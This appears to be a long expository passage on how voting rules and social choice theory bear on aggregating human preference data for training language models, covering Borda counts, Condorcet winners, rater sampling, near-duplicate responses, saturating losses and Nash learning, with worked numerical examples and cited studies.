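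In the group with 51 raters at 1, the response at 1 beats the one at 5 by 51 votes to 49 when there is no noise. With squared distances and k = 0.05, the response at 5 wins by an expected 58.6 to 41.4. The raters at 1 choose their own response only 69% of the time, while those at 9 choose the response at 5 in 92% of cases because the two responses differ much more in squared distance for them. If k is 0.5, the noise almost disappears and the response at 1 wins again. With plain distances, and enough noise that the raters at 1 still choose their own response 69% of the time, the response at 1 wins by an expected 50.5 to 49.5.

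The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logistic curve as the mean-voter argument, but with one set of scores for everyone instead of separate utilities for each voter. Fitting it to a mixed group still gives the Borda order, but raters' noise changes the Borda points. When preferences are weak relative to noise, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to its advantage in utility, so the Borda order approaches the order of average utility. In the noisy example with squared distances, the response at 5 gets an expected 124 Borda points, against 97 for the one at 1 and 79 for the one at 9. With the firm choices in the table, the response at 1 led the one at 5 by 111 to 109.

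A reward model might therefore lean towards the mean if raters' noise tracks the strength of their preferences. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can rely on this, because an analyst must know how noise and preference strength are related to make use of it. They also prove that learning can still go badly wrong under a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its utility rather than to an exponential of it.

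Convergence on the mean can also fail in elections. Duggan notes that noise removes the sudden jumps in vote share that cause problems in several dimensions, but can leave candidates without an equilibrium even in one dimension. Schofield (2007), in *The Mean Voter Theorem*, added valence, which is a candidate's appeal apart from policy. Whether parties converge depends on the differences in valence and on how widely voters are spread. When these prevent convergence, the parties with low valence have to move far from the centre.

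*Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) found the median just as fragile, since no policy near it is an equilibrium if voters have even slight preferences between the candidates. Accuracy and fluency could have a similar effect when raters compare model outputs. A well-written response that takes one side may beat a clumsy one that takes a middle position, and a reward model trained on that choice could learn to reward the position instead of the prose.

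### Rules that pull candidates inward or outward

The table of eight rules held the responses fixed. If candidates can move, the rule also determines which moves benefit them. In 1987, Gary Cox worked out which moves these are under scoring rules, which give each candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a voter's ballot. *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013) restates his theorem for voters spread evenly between 0 and 1.

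Suppose all m candidates stand at the same position x. Voters rank them at random, so each earns the average number of points. A candidate who steps slightly to the right becomes the first choice of everyone to the right and the last choice of everyone to the left. With s₁ points for first place, sₘ for last and s̄ on average, the step does not pay if

s₁(1 − x) + sₘx ≤ s̄

Rearranging gives x ≥ c, where c = (s₁ − s̄)/(s₁ − sₘ). The same argument for a step to the left gives x ≤ 1 − c, so all the candidates can stay together at any position between c and 1 − c. If c is greater than one half, no such position exists.

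For three candidates, c is 2/3 under plurality, 1/2 under the Borda count and 1/3 under antiplurality. Under plurality, three candidates at the centre each get a third of the vote, but one who moves slightly to one side gets almost half. Under antiplurality, the same move hurts the candidate, because the share of voters who rank that candidate last rises from a third to just over half. The Borda count is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so the candidates can stay together only at the median.

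Roger Myerson, quoted by Cahan and colleagues, explains that rules with a high c reward a candidate for moving up among voters who already rank that candidate near the top. Rules with a low c reward moving up among voters who rank the candidate near the bottom.

Plurality's outward pull does not necessarily take candidates to the ends of the line. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that, with enough candidates, every stable arrangement under plurality puts at least one candidate at each voter's ideal position. In the running example, candidates would stand at 1, 4.9 and 9, each serving one camp.

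Training searches for outputs that score well, and that search could follow incentives similar to those of election candidates, even though responses themselves don't plan. If raters see many responses at once and record only their favourite, they are casting plurality ballots. Cox's theorem suggests that a response tailored to one camp would then score better than one of many similar moderate responses. No experiment described here tests this prediction on a model.

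### Instant runoff in theory and simulation

Mukherjee (2026), in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, compared voting rules in simulated two-dimensional elections where everyone votes honestly. The simulator included seven standard single-winner rules (plurality, a two-round runoff, instant runoff, Borda, approval, score voting and a Condorcet method). It also included two proportional systems and an invented rule, the fractional ballot. The eight electorates ranged from broad consensus to several opposing blocs. The main measure was the distance from the outcome to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters.

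In the polarised electorate, 55% of 5,000 voters cluster around (0.72, 0.58) and 45% around (0.25, 0.38). Each camp has one candidate near its centre and one who is more extreme. A fifth candidate stands between the camps at (0.50, 0.48).

| Rule | Distance to the geometric median |
|---|---|
| Plurality, two-round runoff, instant runoff | 0.2321 |
| Best standard rule | 0.0278 |
| Fractional ballot | 0.0043 |

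Plurality and both runoffs elected the larger camp's candidate. Only the candidate in the middle could be 0.0278 from the median, since all the others are much farther away. The positions and spreads of the two camps imply that about 51% of voters prefer this candidate to the larger camp's own, so a Condorcet method would elect it. A slightly tighter larger camp would reverse the result, as the move to 51 raters did in the table of eight rules.

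The fractional ballot's advantage is less impressive than it looks, because its measured outcome need not match any actual candidate. The ballot divides each voter's influence among all the candidates, giving more to the nearer ones, and the outcome is the weighted average of the candidates' positions. The single-winner version elects the candidate nearest to that average, here again the middle one, at a distance of 0.0278.

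Similarly, a language model that gives the response at position 1 half the time and the response at position 9 the other half has an average position of 5, but no user receives a response at 5.

The averaging rule also did not always perform best. In an electorate with one dominant party, two of its three settings did worse than the best standard rule. In another electorate, instant runoff came within 0.0134 of the median, compared with 0.0257 for the averaging rule. Mukherjee attributes that result to where the candidates happened to stand.

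*The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) finds that instant runoff favours moderates, which seems to conflict with Mukherjee's polarised case. The paper proves that when voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, instant runoff always elects someone between 1/6 and 5/6 if any candidate stands there. When only one such candidate is left, that candidate has more than a third of the votes, so they cannot be in last place while three or more candidates remain. Against a single extreme opponent, the moderate wins a majority. Under plurality, by contrast, the winner among many randomly placed candidates is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

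The two results are compatible because they use different standards, and instant runoff can exclude fringe positions without selecting one near the centre. Mukherjee's instant-runoff winner is at 0.72 on the economic axis, which is inside the middle two-thirds but far from the median.

Instant runoff also stops protecting moderates when opinion is polarised enough. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the effect reverses if voters are distributed symmetrically with more than a third in each outer quarter of the line. Instant runoff then cannot elect a moderate over candidates from both extremes. The running example is slightly lopsided but similar, with 45% and 40% of raters in the outer quarters. An article for AIhub, *The moderating effect of instant runoff voting* (2024), describes such polarisation as extreme and unlikely in modern democracies, but raters answering one divisive prompt could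 still be that divided.

Instant runoff is not always more moderate than plurality either. With symmetrically distributed voters and up to four candidates, its winner is never more extreme than plurality's, but with five candidates it can be. In one example, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the candidates are close to 0 and at 1/5, 1/2, 4/5 and 1. Plurality elects the candidate at 1/2, with 30% of the vote. Instant runoff eliminates the two end candidates first, and their votes lift the candidates at 1/5 and 4/5 to about 35% each, so the middle candidate is eliminated next and one of those two wins.

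In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) based their simulations on a large survey of American voters. They placed voters on a line of length 1 and ran 100,000 elections for each state and the District of Columbia. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter in polarised electorates with four candidates. In the realistic version, voters leave distant candidates off their ballots, stay at home if no candidate is close, and misjudge where candidates stand.

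| Rule | Ideal ballots | Realistic ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet method | 0.101 | 0.173 |
| Bucklin | 0.105 | 0.163 |
| Borda count | 0.122 | 0.166 |
| Instant runoff | 0.142 | 0.183 |
| Plurality | 0.197 | 0.203 |

Bucklin voting counts first-place rankings, then adds second-place rankings and so on until a candidate has majority support. With ideal ballots, instant-runoff winners were about 41% farther from the median than Condorcet winners. With realistic ballots, the gap fell to about 6%, and the Condorcet method's winners were not the closest to the median in any state. McCune and colleagues attribute most of the change to incomplete ballots.

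Their misjudgement test is closer to noisy rating. When misjudgement was the only complication, the Borda count's average distance fell from 0.122 to 0.112, while the Condorcet method's stayed at 0.101.

Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House followed the pattern of the running example. Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner because he would have beaten either opponent in a two-way contest. But he had the fewest first-place votes, so instant runoff eliminated him first, and Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin in the final round.

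### When the Borda count finds the middle

Borda's reputation for favouring compromise has a sound basis when three responses lie on a line. Every rater then ranks the middle response first or second. Let m be the share of raters who rank it first. It earns two points from each of them and one from everyone else, an average of 1 + m. The left response earns two points from the share L who put it first, and one from each middle supporter who prefers left to right. Comparing the two totals shows that the left response wins only if

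L > 1/2 + R/2

where R is the share of all raters who put the middle response first and prefer right to left. The same condition holds for the right response, with the directions swapped.

The Borda count therefore picks the middle response whenever neither outer camp has a majority, and sometimes when one does. In the group with 51 raters at 1, the nine raters at 4.9 prefer 1 to 9, so R is zero and 51% is enough for the response at 1 to win. If those nine were at 5.1 instead, they would prefer 9 to 1, and the threshold would rise to 54.5%. The response at 5 would then beat the response at 1 by 109 points to 102, even though a majority still prefers 1 to 5.

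Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count passes over the compromise. They treat prompts as the voters and a model's strategies for answering as the candidates. These utilities fit their description:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

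Borda puts A first, even though C is almost as good as A on two prompts and much better on the third. Plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet method also select A, because it is the best strategy on two of the three prompts. Any rule that uses only rankings fails to account for how small A's advantage is on those two prompts.

They connect this example to backtracking, in which a model checks and revises its own reasoning. Backtracking is often unnecessary on a given problem but useful across many. For 50 questions, they selected pairs of correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This supports the idea that comparisons can penalise a useful compromise, though the annotator was an AI model and the researchers did not train a model on its choices.

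Adding a fourth response can also stop Borda from selecting the middle response, even when neither camp has a majority. Suppose the original group of 45, 15 and 40 raters also ranks a response at 0.9. Every rater prefers the response at 1 to the new one, so 1 gains 100 points, while 5 gains only 55, from the raters who prefer it to the new response. The totals become 205 for the response at 1, 170 for 5, 120 for 9 and 105 for 0.9. Borda now selects 1, although 5 is still the Condorcet winner and nobody ranks the new response first.

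The same problem arises in Mukherjee's polarised election. Given the positions of the voters and candidates, the larger camp's candidate would get about 2.53 Borda points per voter and the one in the middle about 2.42. The larger camp's candidate gains most from the presence of the more extreme candidate on the same side, whom about 93% of voters rank lower. A developer who samples several versions of one camp's answer, some plainly worse than others, could give that camp's best version the same advantage.

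## Choose the raters, the responses and the questions

Before counting any votes, developers choose who does the rating, which responses to compare and what to ask. Each choice can decide the outcome. Under the Borda count, for example, adding weaker versions of one camp's answer can help that camp win.

### Who does the rating

Suppose a model's users are the people in the running example, with 45 at 1, 15 at 4.9 and 40 at 9. If those at 9 are half as likely as the others to sign up as raters, the pool has 45, 15 and 20 people at these positions. Its mean is 3.73 instead of 4.785, and its median is 1 instead of 4.9. A majority of raters now rank the response at 1 first, and it wins under both the Borda count and the Copeland rule. The minimax centre stays at 5 as long as at least one person at 9 takes part, but drops to 2.95 if none does.

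Giving double weight to each of the 20 raters at 9 would restore the original proportions. This works only if the people who signed up agree with those who stayed away, and it cannot represent a group with no raters. Developers also cannot see ideal points, so they have to weight by characteristics such as age and education, which helps only as far as these predict what people want from a model.

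Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried such a correction on language models in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually with quotas, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models that also records raters' demographics. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and the largest panel that could meet them had 145 members.

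The lottery gives the rater with the lowest chance of selection as high a chance as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. One version of the model, the Hard Panel, learned only from a single panel drawn this way. Another, the Soft Panel, learned from everyone, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on rater i's own comparisons, and πᵢ that rater's chance of selection. The Hard Panel's loss is the average of Lᵢ over the 145 members. Averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, it equals

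(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / 145

which is exactly the Soft Panel's loss. Because Lᵢ is an average, raters who judged more pairs get no extra influence.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes with direct preference optimization, changing whose judgments counted but keeping the same type of loss. They tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have 8 billion parameters. Each model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat.

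| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. In direct comparisons with the model trained on all raters, the Hard Panel won 61.8% of the time and the Soft Panel 52.0%.

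The difference between those two figures is a reason for caution, because the two panels have the same loss on average. If representativeness were responsible for the gain, the Soft Panel should have captured much more of it. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel, and it may have been unusually good by chance. The Hard Panel model also saw each of its comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the models trained on all the raters. When the researchers shortened its training so that its parameters moved about as far as the other models' did, the models ranked in the same order, but the Hard Panel model still saw each comparison about 12 times. A model trained on 145 raters picked at random would have been a useful control. Even the Soft Panel's small gain could come from either better representation or less influence for prolific raters, who counted for more in the unweighted model.

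The panel matched American demographics fairly closely, but it was not a sample of Americans, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The experiment is still stronger evidence than a simulation because it trained language models on human judgments, but an AI judge decided which answers fitted the principles.

### Near-duplicate responses

Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are common in training data because developers sample responses from a language model, which tends to give a few basic answers in many wordings. The developer's sampling and filtering mostly determine how many versions of an answer reach the raters.

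Adding responses at 9.5 and 10 to those at 1, 5 and 9 changes the Borda winner from 5 to 9, although none of the original 45, 15 and 40 raters has changed their mind or ranks a new response first. Every rater prefers 9 to both new responses, so 9 gains 200 points. The responses at 1 and 5 each beat both new responses by 60 votes to 40, so each gains only 120. The Borda totals are now 225 for the response at 1, 235 for 5, 280 for 9, 180 for 9.5 and 80 for 10. The response at 5 is still the Condorcet winner.

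This reversal requires raters to notice small differences. Suppose instead that they choose with Bradley-Terry noise and their utility is minus the distance. The response at 9 then beats the one at 9.5 only 62% of the time and the one at 10 only 73%. The expected totals are 236 points for the response at 5 and 222 for the one at 9, so the response at 5 stays first.

Exact copies can change the winner too, but in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, Borda count put B first by 130 points to 120. If we add two copies of B, and raters toss a coin between identical responses, A gets 60 votes against each copy while B gets 50 on average, so A now leads by 240 points to 230.

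Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, set out what a reward model should do instead. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same score, and no other score should change much. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test, and propose a loss that gives crowded responses less weight:

−Σ w(a) w(b) p(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) Σ w(a) r(a)²

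As before, p(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The first sum covers every ordered pair of responses. The weight w(a) is the fraction of all possible responses that lie closer to a than to any other response in the data. The fit then ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, in which a win over b is worth w(b).

The table below shows the weights if the possible responses in the running example fill the line from 0 to 10. In the last column, a response compared with itself counts as half a win.

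| Response | Part of the line nearest to it | Weight | Weighted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0.300 | 51.0% |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | 0.400 | 54.5% |
| 9 | 7 to 9.25 | 0.225 | 46.8% |
| 9.5 | 9.25 to 9.75 | 0.050 | 33.0% |
| 10 | 9.75 to 10 | 0.025 | 29.3% |

The response at 5 ranks first again. The figures for 1 and 5 are the same as they would be without the newcomers, but the figure for 9 has risen from 43% to 46.8%.

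Procaccia and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss passes their test if two conditions hold. The share of raters who prefer one response to another must change gradually as the responses change, and the data must give the true share for every pair. The firm raters in the example violate the first condition because they all prefer a response at 9 to one at 9.01, however small the difference.

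The developer must also decide which responses count as similar and what the full range of possible responses is. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to those decisions. A poor choice of range can bring back the problem the weights were meant to solve. If the line in the example ran from 0 to 20, the response at 10 would be nearest to everything above 9.75 and have more than half the total weight. Since every rater prefers 9 to 10, the response at 9 would win with 73%, against 57% for 5. Without the added responses, 5 would win on this longer line too, so adding them would change the winner.

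Procaccia and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored romance highest, but scored art highest when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. The reweighted model's average scores hardly changed. The researchers built this case to demonstrate the problem and say it does not show how often near-duplicates matter in practice. They did not train a policy.

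### What one comparison per rater hides

The form of the questions limits what any rule can do with the answers. Suppose one response has a utility of 2 for every rater, while another has a utility of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the rest. Both average 2, but a developer might prefer the first because it leaves nobody badly off. If raters are asked only which of the two they prefer, they split evenly, and that split doesn't show which response leaves some of them worse off.

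If we swap the utilities so that everybody finds the second response acceptable, the raters still split evenly. Any rule that uses only the votes, including one designed to protect minorities, must treat these two populations alike, so it cannot reliably choose the broadly acceptable response over the divisive one.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies how much an even split can hide. The table gives three populations that look identical when each rater makes one forced choice between two responses.

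| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater changes their answer when asked again | Raters choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Depending on the case, a developer would want to average out the noise, treat the camps separately or ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between the cases. Asking the same rater again separates lasting disagreement from wavering, and allowing "no preference" identifies indifference. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, lasting disagreement is the variance between raters' average answers, which equals twice the difference between the first two columns of the table.

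The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's underlying preference. A rater who remembers their first answer and repeats it for consistency would appear more certain than they are.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose both quantities are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs that the developer uses to choose between the three remedies. The developer can then choose correctly for one pair of responses, with 95% confidence, using about 61,000 single judgments, 15,000 repeated ones and 1,000 with the option to abstain. Fewer may be enough. In synthetic tests with slightly clearer cases, the method worked reliably with 512 single judgments and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds.

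### Two comparisons per rater

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that asking about many different pairs of responses is no substitute for asking each rater more than once. In their model, a response is a list of numerical features, and a rater's utility is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight that rater gives it.

Imagine one population that cares only about caution, with half wanting more of it and half less. A second population cares only about length and is split in the same way. Ask each rater one of these questions:

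- Do you prefer a cautious, long response or a bold, short one?
- Do you prefer a cautious, short response or a bold, long one?

Both populations split evenly on both questions. But if each rater answers both, raters in the first population choose either the cautious response twice or the bold one twice, while raters in the second choose either the long response twice or the short one twice. The pairs of answers show that the first population disagrees about caution and the second about length.

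Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of raters' weights. A developer can then favour broadly accepted responses by subtracting a penalty for the spread in raters' utilities from each response's average utility. The proof assumes that utilities follow the model and that the developer can produce pairs of responses that differ in any desired direction. Estimating the distribution's finer details accurately requires many more raters.

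Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. They scale every rater's list of weights to the same overall size, which assumes that no camp cares more intensely than another. The earlier example, in which the same votes fitted two different averages, did not make this assumption. If one camp does care more, their method finds the average of the rescaled utilities, which may favour a different response.

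An and Du describe a related result for direct preference optimization, where two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different groups, and richer feedback is again the remedy. An easy first step is to record which rater made each comparison. Ge and colleagues note that developers usually do not do this, although many raters judge dozens of pairs. In PRISM, the average is about 41 pairs per rater.

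### Three-way choices and finer scales

Another option is to show raters three responses and ask which is best. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits evenly. If raters' tastes for the three are unrelated and vary equally, a third of raters will choose each one. If A and B are near-duplicates that appeal to the same people, about half will choose C. Three-way choices therefore show which responses appeal to the same people, which can't be determined from the paired votes in this example.

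*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The proof assumes that the utilities people assign to responses follow a joint normal distribution across the population. Choices between two responses cannot identify the correlations in this distribution, but choices of the best of three identify the entire distribution, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. A normal distribution has a single peak, so the assumption suits a spread of opinion better than a split into two camps. Reliable estimates require every ranking of any three responses to occur reasonably often, and the number of observations needed grows with the square of the number of responses.

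In one synthetic test, researchers used a person's ranking of four items to predict their choice between two others. A model trained on two-way choices was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. The gain was much smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. For the Netflix films with the most ratings, three-way training raised accuracy from 56% to 61%, but a simple model with a single set of scores for everyone also reached 61%. None of these tests involved a language model's responses.

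A developer who collects three-way choices should use them to estimate preferences and avoid simply counting the favourites, which would amount to plurality voting.

Rating scales can also distinguish division from mild disagreement. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that both have 60% approval. On a finer scale, ratings of the abortion policy might cluster at the extremes and ratings of the traffic policy near the centre.

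Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and their answers were also converted to two-point and five-point scales. The task was to predict how one half of the group had answered, using the answers of a few people in the other half. A simple method used the proportions in the small sample, adjusted towards a prior estimate. A trained model did as well as this method with about 44% fewer people on the five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale, but had almost no advantage on the two-point scale.

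To estimate how many people would give a score of −3 or less, the simple method checks only whether each sampled score is −3 or less, so it treats a −2 the same as a +5. The trained model can use the difference between those scores, but it needs data from earlier questions that many people answered to learn how to do so. Developers who reduce five-point ratings to a simple preference discard this detail before they fit any model.

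Ge and colleagues prove that one graded comparison per rater can replace two ordinary ones. The rater reports whether they prefer one response by more than a fixed margin, and for almost any margin the answers are enough to identify the whole distribution. But the margin has to mean the same thing to every rater, and the developer must control both how the two responses differ and by how much. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong a preference is.

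*When Less Is More* (2025) finds that binary feedback can recover a ranking more accurately than graded comparisons. A developer who only needs to rank responses may therefore do better with binary choices, but one who wants to know whether a response divides people needs repeated, three-way or graded answers.

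## Choose a rule that follows the majority or the median rater

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, 60 of the 100 raters rank A first, but standard training gives B the highest score. A developer who collects several judgments per pair can correct this by training on each pair's majority label. An and colleagues propose loss functions that need only one judgment at a time.

### Losses that limit the effect of large margins

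For one judgment, let g be the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. The usual loss and the two new ones are

- Bradley-Terry: −log σ(g)
- Kemeny: σ(−g/t)
- Copeland: −tanh(s(σ(g/t) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)g²

where σ is the logistic function and tanh is a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A smaller t or a larger s makes the curve steeper, and λ sets a penalty on large gaps between scores.

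The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise votes. As t shrinks, the Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each vote the scores contradict and 0 for each vote they match, so the total approaches the number of contradicted votes. In the example, the order A, B, C contradicts 90 votes and B, A, C contradicts 110, so the rule ranks A first.

Both new losses saturate, meaning they flatten out once the gap between two scores is large. The table shows how strongly one judgment pushes the gap towards the rater's choice when t is 1.

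| Current gap in favour of the rater's choice | Bradley-Terry | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. Under Bradley-Terry, the 40 gain influence as A's lead grows, and the two sides balance at a lead of 0.41. Under the Kemeny loss, every rater has equal influence at any given gap, so the 60 always outweigh the 40 and A's lead keeps growing. With a majority of 51, the lead would also keep growing, but more slowly.

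But saturation also means that the Kemeny loss hardly corrects a model that starts out confidently wrong about a pair. At a gap of −4, its gradient is about 55 times smaller than Bradley-Terry's.

The Copeland loss follows the Copeland rule less closely. Averaged over raters, it multiplies each pair's tanh term by the majority's margin, so a 90–10 majority counts four times as much as a 60–40 one, while the Copeland rule counts both as one win. If the penalty λ is tiny and the curve is steep, minimising the loss gives the Kemeny ranking, which puts A first in the example. If λ is large, the scores stay so close together that the curve is almost a straight line, and the loss gives the Borda order, which puts B first. An and colleagues prove that the loss orders any single pair as its majority does, and that in the limit their soft Copeland score counts wins correctly. But it counts wins under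 the learned scores, which may differ from the raters' majorities. Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to majority labels is a more reliable way to get the Copeland rule.

An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score for each. Bradley-Terry missed the Copeland winner when majorities were cyclic or nearly tied. The Copeland loss found it when there was a stable majority, but was erratic near ties. The Kemeny loss came much closer than Bradley-Terry to the Kemeny ranking. In mixtures of groups with different preferences, the Kemeny loss always identified the Condorcet winner, while Bradley-Terry often did not. The researchers did not train a language model with the Copeland or Kemeny loss.

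### A majority cycle among three responses

Models trained with these losses still give every response a score, and no set of scores can represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 100 raters rank three new responses as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

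The rules now give different results. Each response wins one contest, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. A wins under the Kemeny rule, because the order A, B, C contradicts 120 votes and the next best order, B, C, A, contradicts 130. B wins under the Borda count, with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85.

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. It sets the probabilities so that no other distribution would beat it on average. In this example, it gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. B loses to A by 30 votes and C beats A by 20, so the lottery's average margin against always answering A is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20, which is zero. Its average margins against always answering B and always answering C are also zero.

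A maximal lottery is not a form of proportional representation. The lottery's shares here differ from the raters' first choices, which split 40, 35 and 25, and B has the smallest share even though it is the Borda winner.

### Nash learning as a game between policies

A language model produces a distribution over responses, so a developer can train it towards a lottery directly. Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each response separately.

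Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and each tries to write the one that more raters would prefer. The developer looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. The argument is short.

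1. An opponent can always copy π, and a policy wins exactly half its contests against a copy of itself. No policy can therefore guarantee more than one half.
2. For a finite set of responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee one half against every opponent.
3. A policy that wins at least half the time against every other distribution is one that no other distribution beats on average. That is the definition of a maximal lottery.

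*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) also covers indifferent raters. If these raters choose at random, their recorded choices lead to the same lottery.

When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the running example, with 45 raters at 1, 15 at 4.9 and 40 at 9, the model would always give the response at 5. Adding responses at 9.5 and 10 changed the Borda winner to 9, but the lottery would stay at 5. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still shift a lottery, however close the copies are. If two responses split the raters evenly, and a slight rewording of one gains a single extra rater against the other and also beats the original, the lottery gives the rewording all the probability.

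### Five people and three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five rank blue first.

The researchers tested this by training two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons between colour names. They trained one copy using standard RLHF with a reward model, and the other using self-play preference optimization, a Nash learning method in which the policy competes against its own outputs. They repeated the test with green removed, and with three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle.

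| Simulated raters | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two red-green-blue, three blue-red-green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue | Blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | Green, almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

Adding green reversed the result of standard training, although nobody ranked green first. In the cycle, standard training settled on green only because random variation had given it a slightly higher score. The experiment used real language models, so it shows that what the theorems predict can hold in actual training. But the raters were simulated, every answer was a single word, and the researchers chose preferences for which the two rules disagree.

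The example is also a weaker objection to the Borda count than it first appears. The rankings above would arise if blue, red and green were at 0, 5 and 8 on a line, with three people at 0 and two at 6, and everyone preferred closer options. Standard training chose red, a compromise in the middle that nobody ranks last. Self-play chose blue, the majority's favourite, which the other two people rank last.

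### How often majorities form cycles

If cycles were rare, developers could keep using reward models and fit them with a majority-based loss. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, scores can match every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The likelihood of a cycle depends heavily on the assumptions.

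For three responses, drawing the population shares of the six possible rankings at random produced a cycle in about 6% of cases. The figure is similar when three raters each choose a ranking at random, since 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, form a cycle.

With many responses, cycles can become almost certain. Liu and colleagues prove this for any fixed number of raters above two, both when all rankings are equally likely and under the Luce model. In the Luce model, a rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that no cycle exists falls exponentially as responses are added. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses and three raters, and closer to 1/n for larger panels.

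These results describe small panels facing very long lists of responses. If the list stays fixed and the number of raters grows, majorities in the Luce model follow the weights, and cycles disappear unless weights are tied. The proof also requires even the worst response to keep some fixed fraction of the best one's appeal, however long the list becomes, but most of what a language model could write is far worse than that. When raters and responses lie on a single line, cycles cannot occur.

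Evidence from real people is more limited. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies that observed cyclic preferences in human data, but those observations do not establish how common such preferences are among raters of chatbot answers.

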